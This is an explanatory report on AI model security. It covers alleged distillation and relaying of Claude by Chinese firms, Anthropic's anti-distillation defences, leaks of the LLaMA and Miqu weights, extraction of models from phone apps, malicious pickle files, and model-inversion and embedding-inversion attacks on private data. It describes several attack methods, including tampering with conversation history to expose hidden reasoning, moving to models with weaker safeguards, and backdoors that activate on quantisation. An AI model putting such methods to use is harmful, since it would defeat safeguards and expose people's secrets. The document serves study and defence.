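Relaying differs from distillation, as 林 explains. In a relay, the outside model does the customer's task, while distillation produces a student model that can later answer by itself. Anthropic says Moonshot did both, by saving at least some of the exchanges for training. It accuses DeepSeek of doing the same with customers whom DeepSeek selected because they reached its models through other companies' coding tools. Xiaomi's own model answered its customers, but Xiaomi then ran their saved conversations through Claude to produce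 training data.

The requests contained material that the customers probably would not have knowingly sent to an American company. An engineer building a system for a large Chinese state-owned company gave Kimi internal code and working passwords from several firms. An employee of a Chinese technology company asked DeepSeek to analyse the full specifications of the employer's main AI programme. An IT operator for a contractor or agency sent DeepSeek data that included login details for a Russian government database. Anthropic can describe these cases because it inspected the requests during its investigation, so the customers' secrets reached people at Anthropic as well as its servers.

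Before adopting Kimi, a careful customer might read Moonshot's privacy terms, ask where it stores data, and test the model for leaks. None of these checks would apply to a request that Claude answered. Moonshot was deploying Claude while its customers thought it had built the model they were using. Anthropic, which had built Claude, didn't know at first that these customers existed and couldn't have warned them, so only Moonshot was in a position to inform both Anthropic and the customers.

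林 suggests that buyers ask a supplier which companies process their requests, when the service switches to another model, where it stores their data and whether it trains on that data. Buyers can write the answers into a contract. This protects them more from a careless supplier than from a dishonest one, so the advice to keep valid passwords out of test material is useful whatever the supplier answers.

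The evidence for the relays comes from Anthropic alone. Its figure for Moonshot amounts to about 30,000 requests a day, but outsiders cannot tell what share of the service that was without knowing Moonshot's total traffic.

### Denials, and the dispute over "theft"

The accused companies have given few details in reply. Moonshot declined to comment on the September report when Bloomberg asked, and DeepSeek didn't answer a request sent outside office hours. Alibaba had not responded to the June accusation when the Chinese state newspaper Global Times covered it in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quoted Tian Feng, who called distillation a widely used technique and the allegations an attempt to hold back China's progress. Tian is a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic later named among the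 distillers.

In July, China's government rejected American claims that Moonshot had used Anthropic's technology to build its flagship model, insisting that China's AI sector had made its progress independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026). In September, its commerce ministry called the agencies' charges groundless and accused the United States of trying to monopolise the industry. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported in July that independent researchers saw no evidence for the claims about Kimi K3, and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations. The September reports gave more detail about Moonshot, but nothing that lets an outsider trace a particular ability of Kimi K3 to Claude.

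Sokhansanj argues that "theft" is the wrong legal term for distillation. A distiller never obtains the model's weights or code. American copyright doesn't protect machine-written text without enough human authorship, and the AI companies haven't alleged patent infringement. A trade secret has to be secret, but anyone with an account can get a model's ordinary answers. Breaking the terms of service is a breach of contract, but since a 2021 Supreme Court decision that alone generally doesn't count as unauthorised access under the main American hacking law. A company that opens false accounts after a provider has cut it off could still be liable, so Sokhansanj would direct the law at fraudulent access rather than training.

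Part of this argument depended on facts that have since changed. When Sokhansanj wrote the essay in July, there was no evidence that distillers were getting complete hidden reasoning, and Sokhansanj conceded that the case would be different if they were. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both reported that distillers were getting it. Because the companies encrypt or summarise the reasoning to keep it from customers, they now have a stronger claim that it is a trade secret, though that claim would not cover the millions of ordinary answers.

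### How much the copying helped

Critics also question whether the copied data improved the Chinese models much. Interconnects responded to the February disclosure that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, it estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. That is a substantial amount compared with the 20 billion tokens of fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, an open American model. But a student model sometimes gets worse when it learns from a particular teacher model, and large-scale reinforcement learning has to use the student's own attempts, which another company's model can't supply. The essay concluded that distillation was useful to the Chinese companies but not crucial.

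The later figures weaken the first of these objections. In July DeepSeek was generating more than five times as many exchanges per day as Anthropic's February disclosure had attributed to it in total. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens. This estimate is rough, since many exchanges may have been shorter or, like Zhipu's, used for cleaning data. The other two objections still stand, because they concern what a student model can learn from the data rather than how much data it has.

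Anthropic replies that its own experiments found large gains in programming, reasoning and tool use from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It also warns that a distilled model can become more capable in dangerous areas, such as biology and hacking, even when few of the copied answers concern them, and that Claude's safeguards don't carry over to the distilled model. These findings are important if they hold for the Chinese models. But Anthropic chose the models it trained and the training methods in its experiments, and it has an interest in the outcome because it competes with the accused companies and supports American limits on chip exports to China. Sokhansanj proposes that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test how much distillation adds, and whether freely available models already provide the same dangerous abilities.

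A direct test would require training the same model twice, once with Claude's answers and once without. Only the accused companies have the data and training systems to do that.

### The defences of October 2026

In October, Anthropic announced that new defences had cut the amount of data distillers collected by around 90% to 99% (*Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, 2026). Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports the same result as a 10- to 100-fold drop in reasoning tokens. Anthropic calls the evidence early. The figure can include only the distillation that Anthropic detects. Because it measures hidden reasoning, distillers may also still be collecting plenty of ordinary answers.

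The first of three layers of defence limits access to Claude's reasoning. During a long conversation, a developer's program sends the earlier messages back to Claude with each new request, together with the encrypted reasoning. Distillers were altering those messages to make Claude reveal the reasoning. Under a rule Anthropic calls preserved thinking, the API now returns an error if anything before the reasoning has changed. On several newer models, only the account that produced the reasoning, or one linked to it, can reuse it, which makes it harder to move harvested transcripts to a new account after a ban.

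The second layer is a classifier, a program that checks for and blocks attempts to extract reasoning. Anthropic says the classifier's false-alarm rate is below 0.1%. The third layer discourages repeated attempts through tighter usage limits and, since 24 September, charges for requests that the most accurate safeguards block. Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attempt.

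The rule also causes problems for honest developers. A hospital's chat assistant might shorten the early part of a long conversation to save money, or add a reminder of the hospital's rules partway through. Either change can now cause an error. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page for developers, describes replacements for the common edits. Developers can instead discard the affected reasoning, though this can greatly increase the number of tokens Claude writes, which customers pay for. The rule first applied to accounts opened from 31 August 2026. On the newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it applies to everyone, including customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. In this case, Anthropic told deployers what had changed, why, and how to adapt.

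A false-alarm rate below 0.1% is low, but a company that sends a million legitimate requests could still have up to 1,000 of them blocked, and would pay for them. It would at least be able to see that they were blocked. The three agencies recommend a riskier response to suspected distillation, in which the provider subtly alters its answers to make them less useful for training. If the suspicion were wrong, an honest customer would receive worse answers with no warning. Even if it were correct, the altered answers could harm the wrong people, since Kimi's customers were reading Claude's replies without knowing that anyone suspected the account behind them.

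The defences may also protect less than the October figures imply. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that some defences seem to work right after distillation but fail once the student model is trained further.

Distillers can also switch to models with weaker safeguards. Anthropic says that Zhipu, after failing to copy Fable's computer security skills, moved to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because it judged their safeguards weaker. Stronger defences at one company therefore leave the others more exposed. Companies also have a financial reason not to block distillers, who pay for what they use. Anthropic says it turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic and gave up meaningful revenue. Cloud hosts and aggregators that earn money on each request have the same incentive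 to overlook distillation, and less to lose if someone copies the model.

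## The model file: leaks and harmful code

Anyone who copies a model's weights file has the model itself, while a distiller has only its answers. Builders hand over weights files when a customer wants to keep its data in-house, when researchers want to study the weights, or when the model has to run on a phone. The deployer takes a risk too, because some kinds of model file can run harmful code on the computer that opens them.

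### Two leaks

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a language model in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. Researchers could apply for the weights, and Meta decided case by case. A week after the announcement, someone posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board. A Meta spokesperson told reporters that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended the release strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*.

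Meta could do little except ask websites to take the material down. Hugging Face removed copies at Meta's request. Meta (2023) also sent a copyright notice to GitHub, a code-sharing site, about a repository called llama-dl. GitHub applied the notice to a network of 403 repositories, most of them copies of llama-dl. But llama-dl contained a script that fetched the weights from elsewhere, so removing it made the weights harder to find but did not delete them. They were spreading through BitTorrent, a system that no company can switch off, in which downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another.

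Takedowns mainly restrain people who respect them. *Runaway LLaMA*, a news commentary, gives the example of Stanford researchers who fine-tuned LLaMA to follow instructions. They withheld their weights while they discussed the matter with Meta, but people with bad intentions could use the leaked copy of LLaMA.

In a U.S. Senate letter (2023), Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley called the leak of Meta's LLaMA model predictable. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered offering an API or letting researchers run the model in a restricted environment at Meta. Either alternative would have kept the file under Meta's control but ruled out some research, and the senators accepted that having the full model allows work that closed systems make harder. They objected that Meta had apparently done little to prepare for a leak. LLaMA would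 write a note posing as someone's son in need of money, which ChatGPT refused to do, and Meta couldn't add a refusal to copies it no longer controlled.

The second leak began on about 28 January 2024, when a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a language model on Hugging Face. Other users suspected that it came from Mistral, a French AI company, because it expected prompts in Mistral's format. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed this within days, writing that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked an old model in a version that was watermarked and quantised, meaning stored with less precise weights to save space (VentureBeat, *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*). Mistral had built the model from Meta's Llama 2.

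On the model's page, Mensch suggested that the poster "might consider attribution" rather than demanding a takedown. The leaked model was still valuable. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that in early tests by users, it matched or beat Mistral's best freely available model, and in some it beat the stronger Mistral Medium.

### What a watermark can do

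A watermark lets a builder recognise its model later. *THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds. One is a pattern in the weights, which the builder can check only by examining the suspect file. The other is a secret trigger, such as a small square in the corner of an image, that makes the model give a prearranged wrong answer. The builder can check for a trigger by querying a suspect product, even if the thief has encrypted the stolen file.

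Neither kind stops anyone from copying or running the model. A watermark can help to prove where a model came from, but the builder has to mark each customer's copy differently to learn which customer leaked it. Mensch didn't say whether Mistral had done this or had identified the customer from the watermark. Users on the model's page wondered if quantising had removed the mark, and one replied that Mistral had given its partners an already quantised version. Others had already converted the model back to a more precise format, which made it easier to train further.

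Mistral knew which customers had the file, but only each customer could know which of its own employees could copy it. Mistral could have required customers by contract to limit and log that access, which would have been more useful than the watermark was once the file had leaked.

### Models in phone apps

Everyone who installs an app with a model inside it receives the model file. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) examined 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran models on the phone. In 602 of these, a thief could get the models just by unpacking the app. The researchers then ran apps that encrypted their models and tried to copy the decrypted weights from the phone's memory.

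Later teams repeated both tests on newer apps. Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) collected about 210,000 app packages for *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge", a type of survey). THEMIS examined 403 Google Play apps that used TFLite, Google's format for models on phones.

| Study | Sample | Unencrypted or directly extractable | Encrypted models copied from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 1,468 apps | 41% of apps | 18 of 29 |
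| Nayan and colleagues | About 16,500 models | 49% of models | 0 of 10 |
| Huang and colleagues (THEMIS) | 1,366 models | 98% of models | 19 of 21 |

The samples differ too much to show a trend across the rows, though Nayan and colleagues found that the share they could extract from their own collection rose between 2020 and 2023. Sun and colleagues report a 66% success rate against encrypted models, but 18 of 29 is 62%.

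The last column varies mostly because the tools and the apps differed. Nayan and colleagues used the 2020 tool and got no complete model. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a later review, concludes that such attacks often fail outside the laboratory. But some of the apps would not run the model without a local bank account or a phone number from a particular country, which would not hinder a thief who lived there. Of the THEMIS team's 21 encrypted models, the 2020 tool succeeded with 7, and the team's improved version, which also recorded how each app passed data to its model, succeeded with 19. Encryption therefore delays theft more than it prevents it. Even elaborate encryption failed for an online loan app, which encrypted its models for checking identity cards and faces, packed them together and encrypted the package again. Sun and colleagues still found readable copies in memory.

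Many app developers buy these models. SenseTime, which sells face recognition software, had one encrypted model in 81 apps. The model checks that the camera is seeing a live person instead of a photograph, and a fraudster with a copy could practise fooling it without limit. The researchers extracted 18 models, which affected 347 apps in all, so a leak from one app can weaken the products of unrelated developers. SenseTime can't fix this by protecting its own servers, and an app developer who buys the model as a sealed component may not know how well it resists extraction.

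Encryption on a phone takes little computing time. On a Pixel 6, Nayan and colleagues decrypted a one-megabyte model in 0.02 seconds. Lack of awareness and of suitable tools seem to be bigger obstacles. Sun and colleagues warned 12 major vendors whose apps leaked models, and five replied. One hadn't realised that its unencrypted model could leak, and another hadn't understood the consequences. Two said they had no practical way to protect their models, and one of them was waiting for better hardware.

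### What encryption and protected hardware leave exposed

Encryption at rest keeps a stored file unreadable without the key, but an ordinary processor can't calculate with encrypted weights, so the program has to decrypt them before it runs the model. On a phone, the thief may own the device and can inspect its memory once the weights are decrypted. Most of the models that Sun and colleagues list as extracted were still readable in memory just before the app freed it.

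Hardware-protected execution closes this gap by decrypting the weights in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area whose memory the rest of the device, even the operating system, is not supposed to read. But to run faster, 54% of the apps in the 2020 study used the phone's graphics processor, which programs in the protected area can't easily use.

ShadowNet, one of the designs that divide the work, keeps certain layers in the protected area and sends the heaviest calculations to the graphics processor with disguised weights. Nayan and colleagues got it working on the small networks its designers had used, but preparing a model took so much manual work that they doubted many developers would adopt it. In *SoK*, a newer survey, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe ArrowMatch, an attack that can undo the disguise in similar designs for language models. If a designer hides the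 weights (3, 4) by doubling them to (6, 8), for example, the numbers change but the list still points in the same direction. Fine-tuning often changes a public model only slightly, so an attacker can match the directions of the disguised weights with those of the public model and work back to the private ones.

Power use and memory traffic can reveal a model's design even when the weights stay hidden. These attacks are less proven on real products. Nayan and colleagues reproduced one in the laboratory but couldn't get it to work on the models they had collected. Even when hardware protects the model, users still receive its answers, which may be enough to train a copy.

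Protected hardware may be more practical in data centres, where the chipmaker NVIDIA now offers it for graphics processors. A builder could send a customer encrypted weights and release the key only after verifying that the customer's hardware was running approved software. An employee like the one who leaked Mistral's model would then have no readable file to post. But the customer couldn't inspect the weights or change the software without the builder's agreement.

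### Theft with a valid login

Companies often store their models on cloud platforms that also train and run them. On the platforms that IBM's X-Force team studied, an intruder with valid credentials could steal models and training data. *Towards Secure MLOps* reports that the intruder could also corrupt the data and reach connected stores that hold the company's other records. Encryption at rest does little to prevent this, because the platform decrypts files for any account with permission to read them.

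A thief may steal more than a model's weights. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) describes the model repository as a database that holds each model along with its version, performance, input features and training settings. A thief who took all of this would have much less to work out than one who took only the weights. In the typical research project the paper describes, data scientists give the engineers a trained model and a report on its use and test results, neither of which would show which accounts can still download the original.

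The useful defences are ordinary: few accounts with download rights, credentials that expire quickly, and alerts for unusual transfers. Transfer alerts work better for large models. At two bytes per weight, the largest LLaMA is about 130 gigabytes, which is hard to move unnoticed through a well-monitored network. Most of the phone models in the THEMIS study were under 30 megabytes, about the size of a few photographs. A hospital's risk model may be just as small, so restricting who can read it would protect it better than relying on transfer alerts.

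### Files that run code when opened

Attackers can also steal credentials through a model that a company has downloaded. Many builders have saved models with pickle, Python's standard tool for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, which can include calling a function that the file names. This helps programmers save complicated objects, but it means that opening the file can run a command chosen by whoever made it.

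Suppose a hospital engineer downloads a model for reading X-rays. While it loads, code in the file sends the engineer's cloud password to an attacker and then rebuilds a working model. Accuracy tests can't reveal the attack, because nothing is wrong with the model's weights and the theft happens before it receives its first X-ray.

Safer formats contain no instructions to run. A file in Hugging Face's safetensors format has a short header that lists each array of weights, its shape and its position, followed by the numbers. The loading program only copies those numbers into memory. By default, recent versions of PyTorch also block most functions named in a pickle file from running. These measures protect only the loading step. The deployer still needs code that describes how the layers fit together, and a harmful script supplied with a safe weights file can do the same damage. Converting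 an old pickle file to a safer format may involve opening the original, so it is safer to do this on an isolated machine.

File scanners look for dangerous instructions without running them. A scanner with a list of forbidden functions will miss any that its designers left out, including a harmless-looking function that calls a dangerous one. A scanner that permits only known functions is stricter but will reject some harmless models with unusual parts. Even a low rate of false alarms can be a problem when harmful files are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 files are malicious, and a scanner catches 99% of those but also flags 1% of the clean ones. It will pass one malicious file as clean and give 99 correct warnings and 999 false ones. Engineers who see that many false warnings may start to ignore them.

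Cryptographic signing lets a deployer detect tampering with a model file after it leaves the builder. The builder computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key. The deployer recomputes the fingerprint and checks the signature with the builder's public key. If even one weight has changed, the check fails. A valid signature shows that the holder of the key approved this exact file, but that person may be malicious or may have signed a harmful file without knowing it. Fine-tuning or quantising a model also changes its fingerprint, so each company that alters the model has to sign its own version and record which version it started from. Otherwise, the next deployer can't trace the model's origin.

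None of these checks finds harmful behaviour that someone has put into the weights. Huang and colleagues' survey describes an attack that hides a backdoor in a model until someone quantises it, when the rounding of the weights activates the backdoor. A deployer who tests the full-precision model and then quantises it for use on phones would release a harmful version that was never tested, so the tests have to cover the exact file that goes into service.

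A watermark can itself be a backdoor of this kind. As a demonstration, Huang and colleagues' THEMIS tool added trigger watermarks to 327 of the 403 apps, including one that identifies skin cancer. When an image contained the trigger, the altered model reported a different skin condition instead of melanoma. The trigger is very unlikely to appear by accident, and a builder has good reason to hide it from thieves. But it could make the model miss a cancer, so the builder should at least tell any hospital using the model that the watermark exists and how it was tested.

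## Model inversion: recovering private data from a model

A hospital can keep its model file secret and still reveal facts about patients through the model's outputs. For example, an insurer could infer a patient's diagnosis from a risk score. This kind of attack is called model inversion, a name that comes from *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014), a study of models that help doctors choose a drug dose.

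### A patient's genes from a drug dose

Warfarin prevents blood clots, but the right dose for one patient can be ten times that for another. Too little leaves the patient at risk of a stroke, and too much can cause uncontrolled bleeding. Genes account for part of the difference, so medical researchers have built models that predict the dose from a patient's age, height, weight, race, other medicines, and variants of two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9. They often publish the model but keep the patients' records private.

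The attacker in the study has the model, a patient's actual dose and some background facts, but not the genes. The attacker also knows how common each gene variant is and how large the model's errors usually are, which studies often publish too. For each possible variant, the attacker completes the patient's record, runs the model and checks how close its prediction comes to the actual dose. Bayes' rule turns the results into probabilities:

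P(g | y) ∝ P(g) × exp(−(y − f(g))² / 2σ²).

Here g is the genotype (the patient's pair of variants), P(g) is its share of the population, f(g) is the dose the model predicts for this patient with that genotype, y is the actual dose, and σ is the standard deviation of the model's errors.

VKORC1 has three genotypes. Suppose a patient takes 27 milligrams a week and σ is 5.

| Genotype | Prior probability | Predicted dose | Fit to the actual dose | Prior × fit | Posterior probability |
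|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G/G | 0.4 | 35 | 0.278 | 0.111 | 0.19 |
| A/G | 0.4 | 28 | 0.980 | 0.392 | 0.68 |
| A/A | 0.2 | 20 | 0.375 | 0.075 | 0.13 |

The products add up to 0.578, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. G/G and A/G were equally likely before the attack, but A/G is now more than three times as likely. If the attacker doesn't know the patient's weight, the program repeats the calculation for every plausible weight and adds up the results, giving common weights more influence.

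Fredrikson and colleagues trained a dosing model on 2,644 patients from an international collection of records. Always guessing the most common VKORC1 genotype would have been right for 36% of these patients, while the inversion attack was right for up to 58%. A model trained to predict the genotype did only about five percentage points better than the attack. For CYP2C9, neither the attack nor the trained model improved on guessing the most common genotype, which was right 75% of the time. A dosing model can therefore expose one gene but not another, so a deployer would have to test each sensitive input separately.

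### Differential privacy and its price

Raff and colleagues recommend differential privacy to protect against leaks of personal data, but it makes a model less accurate. The warfarin study measured the resulting harm in terms of strokes and deaths.

A training procedure K is differentially private if one person's record can change the probability of any outcome only by a limited factor. For any two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible models,

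Pr[K(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D₂) ∈ S].

The number ε is called the privacy budget, and a smaller budget gives more protection. With ε = 0.1, one record can make an outcome at most 1.11 times as likely. With ε = 1 the factor is 2.7, and with ε = 5 it is 148. Papernot points out that the guarantee holds whatever the attacker already knows. He gives PATE as an example of an intuitive method. It divides the records among many models and takes their votes on each answer, so one patient's record can change only one vote.

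Fredrikson and colleagues added random noise to the function that training minimises. With more noise (ε = 1), the attack beat simple guessing by only about five points on VKORC1. With less noise (ε = 20), it worked almost as well as it did on a model trained without added noise.

They then simulated a clinical trial in which patients drawn from 853 records they had held back took warfarin for 90 days. The starting dose was a fixed 10 milligrams a day, the ordinary model's recommendation, or a private model's recommendation, and a standard medical protocol adjusted it after simulated blood tests. With ε at 5 or below, patients who started on a private model's dose had a higher risk of stroke, bleeding and death than those who started on the fixed dose, up to 1.26 times as high. Private models reduced some risks at ε = 20 or more, but they offered little privacy at those values. The fixed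 dose uses no genetic data, so a hospital that insisted on strong privacy would have done better without any model.

This was a simulation of two early methods on a fairly small dataset, and the same amount of noise does less damage when there are more records. But it shows why a builder shouldn't choose ε without asking the people who will use the model what harm an error could do. Nor is ε enough to compare products. The second private method, which produced an artificial dataset, revealed more about patients' genes than the first at the same ε.

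### Faces and survey answers

The warfarin attack tries every possible value of the missing fact. That is impossible for a face, because even a small black-and-white photograph has thousands of pixels. *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) describes an attack that avoids this search by using the confidence scores that face-recognition services commonly returned with each name.

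The attacker knows a person's name and starts with a blank image. A program calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's confidence that the image shows that person. It adjusts all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises this confidence, then repeats until the confidence stops rising. Fredrikson and colleagues tried this on three models trained on photographs of 40 people. Reconstructing a face took 1.4 seconds for the simplest model and 21 minutes for the slowest.

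To test whether the reconstructed faces were recognisable, the researchers showed each one to online workers alongside five photographs. The workers could choose a photograph or answer that the person wasn't there. For the simplest model, 75% of the answers were correct overall, and when the person was among the photographs, workers picked the right one up to 87% of the time. Random guessing would have been right less than 20% of the time. The paper's introduction also reports close to 95% accuracy for "skilled" workers, but they are defined as people who had already done well on this task, so the 75% is a better guide. The two more complex models produced blurrier faces that fewer workers recognised.

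An attacker needs the weights to calculate the effect of each pixel directly. With only an API, the attacker can estimate it by changing one pixel at a time, which takes roughly 20,000 queries for each adjustment of the image. This worked on the simplest model, but Fredrikson and colleagues estimated that recovering one face from either of the others would take 50 to 80 days. Rounding the scores to the nearest 0.05 made the face unrecognisable, and rounding to the nearest 0.1 left no image.

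Rounding therefore looks like an easy defence, though the team didn't test it against an attacker who adapts. It also does little against some other attacks. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) tested ways of hiding whether a patient's record was in the training data of a model built on Texas hospital stays. Rounding scores to one decimal place reduced the attack's accuracy only from 83% to 81%, while returning just the most likely label reduced it to 73%.

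Survey data was vulnerable for a different reason. BigML, the service that let customers sell predictions, had a public gallery of decision trees. One was trained on a survey about how Americans like their steak, which also asked whether respondents had ever cheated on a partner. Anyone who downloaded the tree could see how many respondents matched each path through it.

Suppose an attacker knows that a colleague took part in the survey and knows all their answers except the one about cheating. Two paths fit those answers. Nine respondents followed the path for "yes", and one followed the path for "no". About 17% of all respondents said yes, so the attacker compares 9 × 0.17 = 1.53 with 1 × 0.83 = 0.83 and guesses "yes".

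On the real tree, every "yes" the attack predicted was correct. It found 21% of the people who had admitted cheating, or about 12 of the 332 respondents. On a second tree, trained on more than 16,000 people's answers about marriage and pornography, it again produced no false positives but found fewer than 1% of those who had watched pornographic films. Average accuracy would hide this sort of leak, because the attack reveals nothing useful about most people but correctly identifies a few.

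BigML knew that its downloadable trees included these counts, but only the survey's owner knew how embarrassing one of the columns was. A warning from BigML would have let the owner remove the counts or offer predictions without sharing the tree. The builder could also have put the sensitive question first in the tree. When Fredrikson and colleagues did this, the model predicted steak preferences as well as in any other arrangement they tried, and the attack did only about 1% better than simple guessing.

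### What counts as a leak

Critics object that much of what is called model inversion is ordinary inference. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* argues that the link between genotype and warfarin dose is a scientific fact that applies to every patient, so an attacker could use the model to infer the genes of someone who never took part in the study. On this view, the model has revealed a fact about human biology, as it was meant to, rather than leaked anyone's record.

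A related criticism of the face attack is that it reconstructs a kind of average of all the images with the same label, rather than one of the training photographs. In a face-recognition model each label belongs to one person, so the average looks like that person. But when the critics ran the attack on a model that sorts pictures into categories such as cats, ships and trucks, they got unrecognisable smears. *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (2018) likewise concludes that inversion produces something similar to the training data only when all the examples in a class are alike.

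When an insurer guesses a patient's genes, the remedy depends on whether the guess came from a leaked record or from general biology, though the patient may not care which. Patients can avoid a leak of their own record by staying out of the training data, and differential privacy can limit such leaks. Neither prevents guesses based on general biological facts. If a model has to reveal such a fact to be useful, Fredrikson and colleagues suggest restricting who can use the model.

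A fair test measures the attacker's success in three situations:

- with the model, on people in its training data;
- with the model, on similar people outside the training data;
- without the model, on the same people, using the same background facts.

The difference between the first two results measures how much leaks from individual records, and the difference between the last two measures what the attacker learns from the model about people in general.

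In the warfarin study, the attack was about three points more accurate on patients in the training data than on others. The difference persisted when the team divided the patients in other ways, so the model did leak something about the training patients in particular. But most of the attacker's 22-point gain would have applied to outsiders as well, so the critics' argument is strong against this attack. It is weak against the attack on the survey trees, which is a clearer case of leaking records because the attack was much less reliable on people who hadn't contributed answers.

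Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, compared several published attacks with what an attacker could infer without the model by using imputation, the standard statistical practice of filling in a missing value from known ones. On census and hospital data, most of the attacks did no better than imputation. When the missing fact was a hospital patient's ethnicity, the best attack that only queried the model was 74% accurate, while imputation and always naming the most common group were each 72% accurate.

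They also developed an attack that inspects the weights to find the units that respond most strongly to the sensitive value. The table shows how often each kind of attacker was right about the 100 patients it was most confident were Hispanic.

| Similar records the attacker already has | Without the model | Querying the model | Inspecting the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 60% | 64% |
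| 500 | 39% | 42% | 51% |
| 50 | 24% | 33% | 50% |

An attacker with only 50 similar records can double its success at recovering private data by obtaining the model's weights, but one with 5,000 gains almost nothing from the model. The deployer of a hospital model therefore needs to consider who is likely to attack it, since a curious employer could learn a lot while an insurer with its own database may learn little. Training with differential privacy did not remove this risk, because the attack mostly exploits what the model has learned about the population.

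### Sharper faces and disputed success rates

On large modern image models, changing pixels directly can produce an image that the model scores highly but that doesn't look realistic. According to *Confidently Wrong* (2026), modern attacks therefore follow a method from 2020 that uses a generator, a neural network that turns a list of numbers z into a picture. The attacker trains the generator on public photographs, or downloads one, and then searches for the list that minimises

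−ln P(person | G(z)) + γ × (penalty for an unrealistic picture),

where G(z) is the generated picture and γ sets how much realism matters. The search can now produce only pictures that the generator is able to make, so the result usually looks like a real face. It may not be the right face, however. The generator fills in skin, hair and lighting from other people's photographs. Most of these attacks require the weights, but *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) describes a version for attackers who see only labels.

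Researchers have reported success rates above 90% for model inversion attacks. They usually measure success by training a second model on the same private photographs and checking whether it identifies the reconstruction as the intended person. In *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) found that the second model often accepts reconstructions that don't look like the target. One such model accepted 89% of them, but fewer than 1% of ordinary photographs of the wrong person. The reconstructions contained patterns that both models associate with the target's name but that people don't see as a likeness.

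Ho and colleagues then used Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose Google model, to compare each reconstruction with four real photographs of the target. In tests on pairs of real photographs, Gemini had recognised the same person 94% of the time and rejected different people 96% of the time. The true success rate, as estimated with Gemini, was below 80% in all 27 setups they checked. The rate fell from 91% to 28% in one setup, and from 73% to under 2% in another, where the attacker's generator was trained on portraits in artworks.

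Other measurements have erred in the opposite direction, making defences look stronger than they are. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, changed a standard attack in two simple ways: they used a different formula to score each attempt and let the search take steps ten times as large. The measured success rate rose from 82.3% to 96.9% against an undefended model, and from 10.5% to 69.2% against one recent defence, which had mostly made the search harder for one version of the attack.

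These higher figures come from the kind of automatic judge that Ho and colleagues criticise, so they don't show that 97% of the faces were recognisable. Smith and colleagues themselves found that the choice of judge matters. For one model, a standard judge recognised 43% of the reconstructions, while a judge trained to resist misleading inputs recognised 90% of the same ones. A builder who reports that a defence reduces leakage to 10% should say which attacks it was tested against and who or what decided that a face matched.

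Smith and colleagues also report that models which resist misleading inputs tend to reveal more recognisable faces, possibly because they rely on features people can see, such as the shape of a nose, which an attacker can recover. The finding is a correlation across 13 kinds of training, and researchers don't yet know whether a practical defence can provide both robustness and privacy. Until then, a deployer who asks for a more robust face-recognition model should also ask for a new privacy test.

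Epic's sepsis model gives a risk score and has no separate label for each person, so these findings don't show that an attacker could reconstruct patients from it. An attacker who knows a patient's score and most of their record could still try to infer a missing test result, as in the warfarin study.

### Embeddings are not anonymous

Deployers may also store private data in a form they don't recognise as private. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text or picture so that similar items get similar lists. A hospital's search tool might store an embedding of every clinical note, so that a search for "chest pain" also finds notes about angina. Because the numbers look meaningless, the hospital may guard them less carefully than the notes.

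An embedding model normally turns the same text into the same list of numbers, called an embedding, every time. If a thief copies a database of embeddings and can use the same model, they can read a one-line test result by embedding "HIV test: positive" and "HIV test: negative" and seeing which matches the stolen embedding. A longer note has too many possible wordings to try them all, so the thief can start with a rough guess and have a program keep revising the words to bring the guess's embedding closer to the stolen one. The thief can also train a second model on public texts and their embeddings until it can turn embeddings back into words.

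Face-recognition systems also store embeddings, called templates. *CLIP-FTI* (2025) describes how attacks on stolen templates have improved. Early attacks trained a network to turn a template directly into a picture, but the faces were blurry. Most newer ones pass the template to a picture generator like those used in model inversion, which produces realistic faces but tends to smooth out the eyes, nose and mouth. *CLIP-FTI* tries to restore these details by giving the generator separate information about facial features. Other methods search for a matching face without access to the recognition model's internals, but they must run the model hundreds of times for each picture.

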